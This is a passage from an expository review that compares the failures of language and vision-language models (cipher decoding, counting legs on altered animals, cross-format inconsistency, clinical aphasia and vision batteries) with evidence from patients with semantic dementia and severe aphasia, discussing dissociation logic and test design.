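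Those figures are now out of date. In a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested a preview version of o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 percent for the least probable messages to 92 percent for the most probable, but it did almost as well on unusual tasks as on common ones. For instance, it correctly formed acronyms from the first letters of words 100 percent of the time and from the second letters 99.9 percent of the time.

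Scores that high can hide a difference in difficulty, so McCoy and colleagues also counted the tokens o1 used while reasoning and found that it used far more for the second-letter acronyms. When they made a sorting task harder by starting every word with "i", o1 did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. They suggested that a component that runs Python code might avoid such problems. Many current models can run code, and a decoding program works equally well on any message.

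GPT-4 most likely does worse on improbable messages than on probable ones because it carries out the steps of the shift unreliably and substitutes common phrases where it fails. Lack of knowledge is a poor explanation, because the model could apply the same shift to probable messages. Trouble reading unusual text doesn't fit well as the main cause either, because McCoy and colleagues found that the probability of the input mattered less than the probability of the output.

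*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports GPT-4o's accuracy on the first, second and third letters of its answers. Accuracy stayed level across the three positions only for English words with a shift of 3, so the model may have memorised whole words in that cipher. Researchers could also test the steps separately by asking a model to copy out the coded text letter by letter, write down each shifted letter, and only then write the message. If it gets all the letters right but still writes a more common sentence, it can follow the procedure and has read the question correctly.

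Another control removes all the evidence. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) gave two small models random strings of letters and asked which of the 26 possible alphabet shifts had produced them. No shift is more plausible than another, so a consistent preference for one must come from the model.

### Counting the legs of altered animals

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, asked five of these models to count the legs of animals in edited pictures. They had an image generator draw well-known animals from the side and add one leg to each, and kept only the pictures that showed the legs clearly. This left 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

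The models, which included o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were right every time about unaltered pictures but averaged 2.12 percent accuracy on the altered animals. Vo and colleagues also altered logos, flags, game boards and other familiar images. Across all seven kinds of image, the models averaged 17.05 percent accuracy, and 75.70 percent of their answers described the familiar version, such as three stripes for an Adidas-like logo that had four.

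The perfect score on unaltered pictures is weak evidence of counting, because a model can answer "four" for any dog without counting. The usual answer on an altered picture is also ambiguous. Each altered animal had exactly one extra leg, so a model that tried to count but missed one would give the same answer. The researchers added a yes-or-no question, "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", but the right answer was yes for every original and no for every altered picture, so a habit of saying yes would produce much the same result as relying on the usual answer.

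For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of pictures, each with an ordinary picture and a version with parts added or removed. They gave 16 models four possible counts to choose from. Average accuracy was 91.6 percent on the ordinary pictures and 49.5 percent on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5, one of the newest models in the study, fell from 96.9 to 47.5 percent. On the altered pictures, the models chose the usual number 39.1 percent of the time and another wrong number 11.4 percent of the time.

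The pictures with parts removed are the best evidence that the errors involve more than careless counting. Models gave the usual number 64 to 67 percent of the time when a part was missing, compared with 22 to 36 percent when there were extra parts. A model that overlooks details should count too few legs, but these models reported legs that weren't in the picture. People rarely made this mistake, which suggests that the pictures didn't make the fourth leg seem hidden behind another. People scored 97.5 percent on the altered pictures, though this was based on majority votes among 25 people, so a typical individual probably did somewhat worse. On the test by Vo and colleagues, people working under time limits scored between about 45 and 96 percent.

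Alzahrani and colleagues then tried several changes to find out why the models failed.

| Change | Gain in accuracy on altered pictures (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Replace the name of the subject with a general word, such as "animal" for "parrot" | Almost none |
| Blur everything except the parts to be counted | 4.3 |
| Warn the model that some pictures have unrealistic counts | 4.3 |
| Let the model reason before answering (four models) | 3.8 |
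| Make the parts to be counted weigh more in the model's internal processing (14 models) | 3.3 |

In the first row, the name made little difference, which suggests that the picture itself prompts the usual number. The last change added no information to the input, so the gain suggests that the models already had some visual evidence they weren't using. The gain is probably overestimated, because the researchers tried 12 settings and reported the best one for each model. None of the changes brought the models close to human accuracy.

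Vo and colleagues had more direct evidence that the models' visual components register the extra leg. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify the number of legs from the activity in those components, and it was right 95.26 percent of the time. A probe could instead learn to detect traces of the editing. Testing it on animals edited in ways that don't change the number of legs would help check this.

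Poor perception may still play a part, but if it were the whole problem, a closer view should solve it. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, gave models crops and enlarged views of the altered region. These helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but had little effect on several open models or made them worse. Without them, GPT-5 scored 78.3 percent on ordinary images and 46.7 percent on altered ones. The test's questions first reminded the model of the usual answer, which makes it harder to answer from the image.

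A more decisive control would be to have models count similar shapes that have no usual number. If a model can count five thin sticks attached to a blob but not five legs on a dog, its vision is good enough for the task. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) describes a test that includes scenes of coloured circles for a similar reason. The paper also reports that worked examples can help models rely on the image, whereas Vo and colleagues found that examples of altered animals didn't help.

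Newer models do much better on the original test. In *SABRE*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) report that Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 60.3 percent. The best counting score in the 2025 study was 20.25 percent, although the newer figure also covers yes-or-no questions. Lan and colleagues then made 100 new pictures of things with an unusual number of parts, such as a chair with five legs. Six models from 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored between 14 and 26 percent on these.

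The low scores on the new pictures don't measure how often these models fail in general, because the researchers kept only pictures that Gemini 3.5 Flash had got wrong. Whether a model fails one picture in 20 or 19 in 20, it would score close to zero on pictures chosen from its own failures. The models also had to answer at once, without explanation. Gemini had the highest score of the six, although it had failed all 100 pictures at first. This may be partly because reviewers could repair pictures and correct the answer key in between, and the model may also not give the same answer every time.

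### Where the likeness to semantic dementia ends

The models' errors resemble those of semantic dementia, but they don't come from lost knowledge. A patient who draws a duck with four legs has lost knowledge about ducks, whereas a model that answers "four" for a five-legged dog is applying correct information about dogs when it should be using the picture. Patients also drew best when they could copy a picture, while the models fail even when given the picture.

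Rarity also means something different in the two cases. For patients, the things themselves are rare, whereas an improbable message in the cipher tests could consist entirely of common words in a rare sequence. Models often know far more about rare things than any one person does. *BabyVision* (2026) describes an "inverted competence profile", in which models do well on expert-level questions but struggle with basic perception. It notes that Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.8 percent on MMMU, a demanding test of specialist knowledge that uses images.

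Insects, for example, were among the hardest subjects for the models that Alzahrani and colleagues tested, with 20 percent accuracy on the altered pictures. But the models gave the usual number for 73 percent of those pictures, which would be unlikely if they hadn't learned it. Someone who had forgotten how many legs a beetle has would make more varied errors.

### The same question in another format

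*Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 15 models gave the same answer to a question presented as text, as an image of the text, and as a mixture of the two. The study also had each model transcribe the image, and compared answers only for questions the model had transcribed perfectly. The share of questions with the same answer in all three formats ranged from 6.6 percent for a small DeepSeek model to 90.7 percent for GPT-5-mini. *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models* (2026) lists several other studies that found the same kind of inconsistency.

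These percentages are hard to interpret without allowing for chance, as with the item-consistency calculation for patients. Part of the test was newly written algebra problems, which no model could have seen in training. If a model's failures in the three formats were unrelated, the share of problems it solved in all three would be its three accuracies multiplied together. The table compares that figure with the agreement van Sprang and colleagues observed.

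| Model | Text | Mixed | Image | Expected if failures are unrelated | Observed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 98.7% | 95.3% | 97.3% | 91.5% | 91.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.7% | 95.3% | 97.3% | 89.7% | 92.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 61.3% | 62.0% | 24.8% | 39.3% |
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 48.0% | 46.0% | 48.7% | 10.8% | 24.7% |

GPT-5-mini's answers agreed across formats almost exactly as often as they would if its errors in different formats were unrelated. Its high agreement therefore mostly reflects its accuracy, and it made too few errors to show whether they fall on the same problems. GPT-4o-mini's agreement was much lower, but well above the rate expected from unrelated errors. Some of that excess may come from giving the same wrong answer each time, but most of it probably arose because certain problems were hard for the model in every format.

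Success in any one format is good evidence that the model has the necessary knowledge, if it couldn't have guessed the answer. On four-option questions, guessing in three formats gives at least one correct answer 1 − (3/4)³, or 58 percent, of the time. Numerical answers to school mathematics problems are much harder to guess. On a set of these problems, the small model Phi-4 solved 85.9 percent in at least one format but only 36.7 percent in all three. For about half the problems, then, it could find the answer but didn't do so reliably. It had transcribed these problems correctly, so misreading the letters wasn't the cause.

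When a model answers a question differently in text and as an image, the format may not be the cause, because the model might change its answer just as often between two wordings of the same text. Researchers could find out by including two text versions and two image versions of each question. If answers differ more often between text and image than between two texts or two images, the format itself makes a difference.

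Multiple-choice and open questions make a different comparison, because the options in a multiple-choice question can help or mislead. *LongAudioSpan* (2026) gives results for identical questions about audio recordings in both formats. Models clearly passed both versions in 21 percent of cases and failed both in 15 percent. They succeeded only with multiple choice in 19 percent and only with open answers in 6 percent. The remaining 39 percent or so had partly correct open answers. Leaving those out, the two formats gave the same result in 36 of every 61 cases, or 59 percent, when chance alone would produce about 48 percent. Cohen's kappa is then

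κ = (0.59 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48) ≈ 0.21,

which is low.

Other comparisons found less disruption. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that GPT-5's accuracy was about 15 percent lower when it answered news questions without answer options, but that the ranking of the six models tested held up. *PsychiatryBench* (2025) posed 514 psychiatry questions both in sets that share one list of answers and separately. The best models did about equally well either way.

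Scoring open answers can itself create disagreement. *TRIAD* (2026) matched each open answer to one of the original options by its wording and counted any answer that matched none as a disagreement. A model that expressed the right answer in other words would then appear inconsistent.

A model that succeeds only with multiple choice may have recognised an answer it couldn't produce, ruled out the others, or guessed. To distinguish these, a tester can show the options after a failed open answer, much as an examiner offers pictures to someone who can't name an object. The tester can then repeat the question with new foils in a new order. A model that guessed, or that relied on one set of weak foils, is unlikely to keep choosing correctly over several rounds. When a model fails only with multiple choice, the failure points more directly to the foils. On one summarising question in *LongAudioSpan*,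 all five models gave the right answer in their own words, but four picked a more dramatic option when given the list.

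## Severe aphasia with intact reasoning

Severe aphasia can have nearly the opposite effect of semantic dementia, which takes away knowledge but leaves sentences well formed. Some people with global aphasia, which impairs both speaking and understanding language, can't follow a simple sentence but can still do arithmetic, solve logic puzzles and work out what someone else believes. In conversation they seem far more impaired than they are, whereas many people with Wernicke's aphasia seem less impaired than they are.

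### Arithmetic without grammar

Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, tested three men in their late fifties with extensive left-hemisphere damage. The men could match most single words to pictures but couldn't reliably tell "The man killed the lion" from "The lion killed the man". Such sentences are reversible, because either party could be the killer and only the grammar shows which. Arithmetic also has reversible expressions, such as 59 − 13 and 13 − 59, which contain the same numbers, with only their order showing which to subtract.

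| Task | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming pictures aloud (of 60) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Spoken reversible sentences (of 100) | 49 | 32 | 38 | 50 |
| Written reversible sentences (of 100) | 42 | 43 | 49 | 50 |
| Reversible subtractions (of 40) | 40 | 35 | 37 | Close to 0 |
| Reversible divisions (of 40) | 37 | 34 | 38 | Close to 0 |
| Expressions with brackets (of 64) | 45 | 52 | 43 | Close to 0 |

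The three men's bracket scores were mediocre, but they seem to have rarely ignored the brackets. In 36 ÷ (3 × 2), someone who respects the brackets gets 6, and someone who works from left to right gets 24. Only 7 of the men's 52 total errors were the left-to-right answer. Most of the rest were presumably slips in the arithmetic.

The researchers also asked the men to write a number between two whole numbers, then a bigger one that still fell between them, and so on. S.O. wrote 2.9, 2.99 and 2.995, then 2.997 and 2.999, and then went back to adding digits. He could keep applying a rule to its own output, although he couldn't put together a clause.

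S.A., at least, is unlikely to have been calculating silently in number words, because he matched spoken number words up to 20 with their written forms only 43 percent of the time. He made no errors with digits in the same range, and he got 19 of 20 additions right in a set that included three-digit numbers.

"Intact" is too strong for some of these results. S.O. had been a university professor with advanced mathematical training, yet he got only 11 of 20 ordinary divisions right. The study had no healthy comparison group for the arithmetic, so we can't tell how much ability the men had lost. S.O. had also kept some grammar, since he correctly judged whether a written sentence was grammatical 35 times out of 40. S.A. and P.R., who scored 26 and 21 on that test, are better evidence that arithmetic can survive without grammar.

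### Causes, beliefs and pictured events

Varley had already tested S.A., a retired police officer, on other kinds of reasoning. *Global aphasia and the language of thought* (Adams, 2020) describes a task in which S.A. saw a picture of an event, such as a car that had hit a tree, and pointed to its likely cause. The options for the car were an alcoholic drink, a helicopter and an axe. He also scored at the 84th percentile on a standard intelligence subtest that involves arranging pictures to tell a story.

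Testing whether S.A. could reason about beliefs took more preparation, because the examiner first had to teach him what the questions meant. He guessed how many balls were in a bag while looking at a card with a thought bubble and the word "think", then counted them while looking at one that said "really". After that, the examiner could show him a pillbox full of buttons and ask what another person would think was inside. Adams reports that S.A. made some errors but did well above chance. Another man with severe aphasia, M.R., got five out of five on similar questions.

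*Communicating without a functioning language system* (Willems, Benn and colleagues, 2011) examines how people with severe aphasia understand one another's intentions. In the study's game, the sender knows where both players' tokens should end up on a small grid and can tell the receiver only by moving a token. According to Adams, a man known as S.T. succeeded 80 percent of the time as the sender and 79 percent as the receiver.

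*The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* (Ivanova, Mineroff and colleagues, 2021) provides the cleanest comparison, using pairs of line drawings. In one pair, the first drawing shows a police officer arresting a criminal, and the second shows the criminal arresting the officer. S.A. and P.R., by then 68 and 70, judged whether each event was plausible. Recognising the characters wasn't enough, because both drawings showed the same two people. In a separate test with the same drawings, they decided whether a sentence such as "the cop is arresting a criminal" matched the picture.

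| Task (guessing gives 50%) | S.A. | P.R. | Healthy average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the pictured event plausible? | 91.0% | 84.6% | 95.7% |
| Does the sentence match the picture? | 60.8% | 46.4% | 98.3% |

S.A. scored about 5 points below the healthy average on the first task and 37 points below it on the second. P.R.'s score of 84.6 percent was good, but about three standard deviations below the average. Ivanova and colleagues suggest that healthy people may get a little extra help from language, for instance from knowing that "is arresting" follows "cop" more often than "criminal".

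Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) extended this work to logic in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*. S.A., now 78, and G.S., a 50-year-old man, had to work out the hidden rule that changed one list of numbers into another. For example, 5, 7 became 7, 5, 7, and 6, 8 became 8, 6, 8. S.A. worked out 19 of 25 rules and G.S. 39 of 40, and neither differed significantly from healthy people. Michalowski reports in *Separating logic and language* that both patients could explain the rules they had found with gestures or a sketch. S.A. also completed 25 of 30 geometric patterns and G.S. 26, well above average for their ages.

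The evidence comes from fewer people than the number of studies suggests, because S.A. took part in the early work on causes and beliefs and in the 2005, 2021 and 2026 studies. Kean and colleagues explain that such severe cases are rare, and that milder ones would be weaker evidence because the person might be reasoning with whatever language remained.

These three men show that arithmetic can survive severe aphasia, but they are not typical of people with aphasia. *Evaluation of the SWAN Game‐Based Approach to Re‐Building Numeracy Skills in Aphasia* (2026) reports that number skills varied widely among its participants, and that two people with Broca's aphasia had severe difficulty with numbers.

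### Is language mainly for communication?

Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson used evidence of this kind in a 2024 *Nature* article, *Language Is Primarily a Tool for Communication Rather than Thought*. They argue that language isn't necessary for thought, because some people with severe aphasia reason well, and that it isn't sufficient, because some people speak fluently and grammatically despite serious problems with reasoning. They also argue that the design of languages makes sentences easier to produce and understand. For example, common words tend to be short, and words that depend on each other tend to be close together. *Scientific American* compares language in this role to telepathy, since it lets people pass on thoughts they already have.

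The first two parts of the argument are stronger than the third. A code that is efficient for communication can also be useful for thinking, as is the case with written arithmetic.

The aphasia cases also provide little evidence about how children develop these abilities, because all these men learned to count, calculate and understand other people while they had normal language. Varley and colleagues accept that grammar might help children learn mathematics, even if adults can then manage without it. The men also still knew the meanings of many words. S.A. and P.R. matched about nine in ten spoken words to the right picture, so their results are better evidence that people can think without grammar than that they can think without words.

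In brain scans of healthy people, Ivanova and colleagues found that the language areas became more active when people judged whether a pictured event was plausible, though less than when they judged sentences. People might have been describing the pictures to themselves, but *The Language Network Reliably “Tracks” Naturalistic Meaningful Nonverbal Stimuli* (2024) argues against this, because the same areas respond when people merely watch something meaningful. But S.A. did the task with most of these areas destroyed, so the task doesn't require them.

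The scans fit the argument better for logic. When people read syllogisms such as "If the block is large, then it is not yellow", Kean and colleagues found that the language areas responded about as strongly as they did to ordinary sentences, and no more strongly to hard syllogisms than to easy ones. The simplest explanation is that these areas process the wording of the problem and other areas solve it.

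Other researchers point out that people with more severe aphasia tend to do worse on nonverbal tests. Kean and colleagues reply that language areas lie close to areas with other functions, and a stroke can easily damage both. A second objection is that repeating words can disrupt a nonverbal task. They respond that doing any two things at once is hard, so to support the objection, the verbal distraction has to cause more trouble than an equally difficult nonverbal one. Hino, Umejima and colleagues (2025), in *Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought*, start from the opposite position, that language is critically involved in conscious thinking, but acknowledge that neuroscientific evidence for this is scarce.

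### From a dissociation to separate abilities

S.A. did well with pictures and badly with sentences. This single dissociation could arise if both tasks depend on one general ability and the sentences demand more of it. Healthy volunteers scored slightly better on the sentences than on the pictures, which counts against this explanation, but a task that is easy for a healthy person may still be the first to fail after damage. *Language deficits, localization, and grammar* (Dick, Bates and colleagues, 2001) reviews evidence that grammatical deficits occur in several kinds of aphasia and even in people without brain damage, so grammar may be fragile whether or not a separate part of the brain handles it.

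A double dissociation gets around the problem of difficulty. Suppose that scores on tasks A and B both depend on a single ability, r, and that more of it always means a higher score. Person 1 beats person 2 on task A, while person 2 beats person 1 on task B. Then

f_A(r₁) > f_A(r₂), so r₁ > r₂

f_B(r₂) > f_B(r₁), so r₂ > r₁.

The two conclusions contradict each other, so a single ability can't explain the scores. This holds whichever task is harder, because each line compares two people on the same task.

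The results for semantic dementia and severe aphasia come close to this pattern. On the picture version of Pyramids and Palm Trees, S.A. scored 50 out of 52, while G.C., who had semantic dementia, scored 35. On sentence comprehension, the Brazilian patients with semantic dementia averaged 89 percent, while S.A. scored 61 percent on the sentences about the police officer and the criminal. However, these were different sentence tests in different languages, and the argument requires results from patients who all took the same two tests.

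Even a perfect double dissociation shows only that more than one thing is involved. Varley and colleagues give two explanations of their results, and the men's scores fit both. The brain may have one mechanism for grammar and another for the structure of arithmetic, or it may have a single mechanism for both that these men could still access through digits but no longer through words.

David Plaut raised a more basic objection in *Double Dissociation without Modularity* (1995). He examined a neural network that read words through their meanings and had no part reserved for concrete words such as "chair" or abstract ones such as "truth". Damaging one set of connections nevertheless impaired its reading of abstract words more, while damaging another set impaired its reading of concrete words more. Plaut also ran many separate trials in which he removed the same number of connections, chosen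 at random, from the same place. The results varied so much that a researcher who picked the most striking cases could have reported a misleading dissociation.

One reply is that the dissociation did reveal something real, because the two sets of connections had different functions, though not the ones that the labels "concrete" and "abstract" suggest. Selection is a more serious worry here, since researchers sought out S.A. and P.R. for their unusual profiles. But chance variation is a poor explanation for why someone would, for over twenty years, do well at arithmetic, logic and pictured events but score close to chance on sentences.

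*What Can We Infer from Double Dissociations?* (John Dunn and Kim Kirsner, 2003) argues that double dissociations don't prove that separate modules exist, even though separate modules would produce them. Similarly, a car that struggles to turn left and another that struggles to turn right don't show that cars have two steering systems. No two tasks are exactly alike, so with enough patients, researchers could find a dissociation between almost any pair and would have to keep adding modules to explain the results.

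This objection succeeds against anyone who treats the inference as a proof, but most scientific inferences are judged by how well they explain all the known evidence. A single dissociation between two tasks is weak evidence. The pattern is much harder to explain away when patients fail many varied language tasks but pass many varied reasoning tasks, and brain scans of healthy people separate the tasks in roughly the same way.

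The inference also depends on the assumption that damage removes part of a normal system and leaves the rest unchanged. S.A. had lived with his injury for more than 22 years when he judged the drawings, long enough for his brain to reorganise. Ivanova and colleagues reply that even if a brain had reorganised, the result would show that areas outside the normal language network can do the task. They are right, but the result would no longer show how healthy people do it. G.S.'s case is less open to this objection, because he solved 39 of 40 rules only about two years after his stroke.

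### Which premises apply to models

The same argument against a single ability applies to models. If one model beats another on grammar but loses to it on arithmetic, no single quantity called "capability" can explain both results, provided the differences are larger than the ordinary variation between runs.

The premise about subtraction doesn't apply to models, because a model that fails a test usually hasn't lost an ability. It may never have had the ability, or may have it in a form the test doesn't detect.

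Researchers also can't assume that models share a design. Findings from one patient can apply to people in general because human brains are organised in broadly similar ways. Models differ in architecture, training text and later training, so a dissociation found in one may be absent from the next version of the same product. Hope Kean said in an interview for Dolan's *Neuroscientists demonstrate that logical reasoning does not require language* (2026) that the separation of language and reasoning found in people need not be the only design that can support complex thought, and that artificial systems may reach similar abilities by very different means.

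One advantage of models as subjects is that researchers can look inside them. Hanna and colleagues did so when they compared circuits for formal tasks, such as choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet", with circuits for functional tasks, such as giving the capital of France. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. If formal abilities had their own network, formal circuits should overlap heavily with one another and hardly at all with functional ones.

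| Circuits compared | Median overlap | Median share of performance recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 and 0.05 |

The overlaps in the first column are small but larger than chance would produce. Each circuit contained only a few percent of the model's connections, and two random circuits of 2 percent each would have an overlap of about 0.01. The English wording of the functional questions doesn't fully explain the overlap, because one model's circuit for plain sums such as 25 + 3 also overlapped slightly with the formal circuits, as did the circuits for repeating the last of four random tokens. Much of the overlap came from multilayer perceptrons, which were part of every circuit at every depth of the models.

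For the last column, the researchers ran one task's circuit on another task. They calculated

F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅),

where m is the whole model's performance, m_C is its performance when only the circuit works normally, and m_∅ is its performance when nothing does. A value of 1 would mean that the circuit does the other task as well as the whole model. There are two figures for mixed pairs because either circuit can attempt the other's task.

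On this measure, the division between formal and functional tasks does appear, and it became clearer when the researchers repeated the analysis with individual neurons. They think this measure is better because it gives more weight to the parts that matter most. Still, the median formal circuit recovered only about a ninth of the model's performance on another formal task, whereas S.A. lost nearly all his grammar but kept nearly all his arithmetic. The five models had between 2 and 8 billion parameters and had not been trained to follow instructions, so the division could be sharper or weaker in current systems.

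### When a test hides an ability

P.R. judged 85 percent of the drawings correctly, but he scored at chance when sentences accompanied the same drawings. Someone who gave him only the sentences might conclude that he didn't know who arrests whom. Any test in words has this weakness, because the person has to understand the question, know the answer, and express it.

The same problem can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model X computes the correct answer to 80 percent of a set of questions but gives its answer in a usable form only 60 percent of the time. Model Y computes the correct answer to 60 percent and gives its answer in a usable form 95 percent of the time. If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, X scores 0.80 × 0.60, or 48 percent, and Y scores 0.60 × 0.95, or 57 percent, even though X computes more correct answers.

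Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank's *Auxiliary Task Demands Mask the Capabilities of Smaller Language Models* (2024) borrows the idea of task demands from research on children, who may fail a test because the instructions are confusing or the answer is hard to express. For grammar, they compared asking a model to judge sentences with checking which of two sentences it gave a higher probability. For reasoning problems, they compared having the model produce an answer with scoring the answers it was offered. The less demanding methods gave higher scores, and the difference was greatest for models with fewer parameters and less training.

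The models tested are now old, and current ones rarely have trouble with answer formats. But the finding still matters for claims that an ability appears suddenly at a certain model size, because larger models may have gained the ability to take the test rather than the ability it is meant to measure.

Easier methods can also flatter a weak model. With two options, a model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest will score

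k + (1 − k)/2.

The gain from guessing is (1 − k)/2, which is largest when k is small, so weak models would benefit most from multiple choice even if producing an answer added no difficulty. The comparison for grammar is more convincing because a model that guesses gets half the items right by either method.

*Anthropocentric Bias and the Possibility of Artificial Cognition* (Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf, 2024) describes two ways people judge models too much by human standards. One is to assume that a failure always shows a missing ability, when something incidental to the ability may have caused it. The other is to dismiss a successful strategy because people wouldn't use it. The paper recommends combining careful behavioural tests with studies of what happens inside the model.

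The first warning needs a limit, because a model's defenders can blame any failure on the test. Those who do should predict a change that would let the model succeed, such as a simpler answer format. If the model still fails after that change, their explanation was probably wrong.

When someone answers correctly by using an unusual strategy, it is useful to test how far the strategy works. To say how many counters were in front of him, P.R. counted aloud from one and stopped at the right number. This worked for every quantity from 1 to 20, so he did have the ability, but he couldn't name zero, which isn't in the sequence people learn to recite. The examiners found that limit because they had included zero in the test.

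## Clinical tests given to language models

Some researchers have given language models actual clinical tests, changed as little as possible. This lets them compare the models' scores with existing scores from patients and healthy people. But clinicians wrote these tests for people who can see, hear, speak and remember, and adapting a test to a model can remove the part that made it informative.

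### The Text Aphasia Battery

*The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB)* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2025) adapts the Quick Aphasia Battery, a clinical test that takes about 15 minutes at the bedside, for models that only read and write. *A quick aphasia battery for efficient, reliable, and multidimensional assessment* (Wilson, Eriksson and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial of the original test with 69 people who had had strokes and 14 healthy people.

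| Quick Aphasia Battery | Text Aphasia Battery |
|---|---|
| Level of consciousness | Dropped |
| Connected speech, rated for 10 features | Five written answers, scored for 19 features |
| Word comprehension: match eight words to pictures | Five questions with six written options each |
| Sentence comprehension: 12 yes-or-no questions | Five yes-or-no questions |
| Picture naming | Dropped |
| Repetition: six items | Five items to copy exactly |
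| Reading aloud | Dropped |
| Motor speech | Dropped |

Roll and colleagues dropped the tasks that require sight, hearing or speech. Many current models accept pictures, so a tester could now restore picture naming.

Four of the five writing prompts concern the writer's own life, such as "Tell me about your first job." A model has never had a job, so the researchers set up an ordinary conversation to keep the model from pointing this out. This part measures fluency and coherence, because the scorer looks for features of aphasia, such as wrong words, missing grammatical endings and empty phrases, and doesn't check whether the answer is true.

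The word comprehension task was changed substantially for language models. In the clinical version, the examiner says "lion" and the person finds it on a card showing three animals and three musical instruments. The model instead gets the question "Which one is an animal with a mane?" and the options lion, drum, violin, giraffe, boot and boat. The model's version tests only links between words, and "lion" and "mane" often occur together in text. Some foils are also weak. The answer to the question about making music is "violin", the only instrument among the options. The question about the mane has a second correct answer, since giraffes also have manes. In the published list, the right answer comes first in all five questions, so a model that always picks the first option gets full marks unless the tester shuffles the options.

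Three of the five sentence questions have the answer yes, so a model that always says yes scores three. Both questions in the passive voice are among them: "Are babies watched by babysitters?" and "Are witnesses questioned by police?" A model could ignore the grammar and answer correctly because babysitters usually watch babies. Wilson and colleagues also give the example "Are doctors treated by patients?", where that shortcut fails. They subtract the marks that guessing would earn, too. With the same correction, three out of five becomes

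(3 − 2.5) / 2.5 = 0.2,

or 2 on their ten-point scale.

A program that always picks the first option and always says yes would get 8 of the 10 comprehension items right without understanding them. It could also copy the repetition items, which include "catastrophe" and "The sun rises in the East." Roll and colleagues treat the repetition items as a test of whether a model can copy text faithfully. The scoring is case-sensitive, so "House" for "house" is an error, although the two sound the same when spoken.

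A high score is thus very weak evidence of understanding. If the model has been trained to follow instructions, a low score is more informative, because only a serious problem would make it fail such easy items. Roll and colleagues acknowledge that five items per subtest is few, and they plan to add harder foils and better balance yes and no answers. An easy test can still serve their aim, which was to detect language breakdown, including in deliberately damaged models.

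### Agreement about the written answers

An automated scorer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marks each of the 19 features as present or absent in the written answers. To check it, Roll and colleagues had speech-language pathologists rate 561 texts, 306 from people with aphasia and 255 from damaged models. Two or three experts rated each of 82 texts, and the researchers used these ratings to calculate Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement.

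| How they averaged kappa over features | Between experts | Scorer and expert majority |
|---|---|---|
| All 19 features count equally | 0.061 | 0.794 |
| Only features that occurred | 0.215 | 0.381 |
| Common features count more | 0.286 | 0.255 |

The high score of 0.794 comes mainly from features that never occurred in the 82 texts. The scorer never reported these features either, so the calculation gave it a perfect 1 for each. The experts got 0 for each because their kappa was undefined. The averages imply that roughly 13 of the 19 features were absent. A program that marked every feature absent in every text would therefore average about 0.68 (13/19).

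Roll and colleagues rightly prefer the weighted figures. On these, the scorer comes close to the experts, but partly because the experts agreed so little with each other. Their most telling example is repetition of a word or phrase that doesn't fit, which occurred in 34 percent of the texts. Two raters who each marked it that often at random would agree on 55 percent of texts, and with a kappa of 0.286 they would still agree on only 68 percent. The comparison also favours the scorer a little, because a majority verdict is usually less erratic than a single expert's.

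Agreement was much higher on the original battery, where the correlation between two trained raters was at least 0.91 on every summary score. Those raters worked from recordings and combined many items into each score, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a written transcript omits the pauses and effort that help a clinician decide whether someone is searching for a word.

### Eye tests for models that accept images

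Gene Tangtartharakul and Katherine Storrs kept the clinical tests nearly intact and chose models that could take them. The University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) summarises their study, which gave 51 visual tests to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro in late 2024. Of the tests, 29 came from clinical sets such as the Birmingham Object Recognition Battery, which neurologists use with stroke patients, and 22 came from experimental psychology. The models named objects, judged whether two things were the same, chose the closest match to a sample, or answered yes or no.

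Published norms existed for 24 tests, and the researchers recruited 60 people online to supply norms for the rest. They then applied the usual clinical rule,

z = (model's accuracy − healthy average) / healthy standard deviation,

and counted a score as impaired if z was below −2. If scores follow a bell curve, a healthy adult falls below that line on about one test in 50. GPT-4o and Claude did so on 18 of the 50 tests that had the necessary norms, and Gemini on 16.

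The models matched or beat people at naming objects from outlines and silhouettes. They did badly at comparing line lengths, judging whether the gaps in two circles were in the same place, and matching unfamiliar blobs. The answer format could explain part of this difference, because most of the object tests required a name and most of the others required a comparison. The Birmingham battery provides a better contrast, because the models named letters and shapes as well as people did when these were separate, but much less well when they overlapped. Both versions require names of the same things, so neither the format nor missing knowledge explains the drop.

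The overall pattern of results is more reliable than the individual labels of impairment. One of the clinical sets has only five trials per test, and the cutoff for impairment is high because healthy people make few mistakes. If the cutoff were 80 percent, a model with a true accuracy of 80 percent would still fall below it about a quarter of the time, by getting three or fewer trials right. But the three models had very similar profiles across the 51 tests, which chance would not produce.

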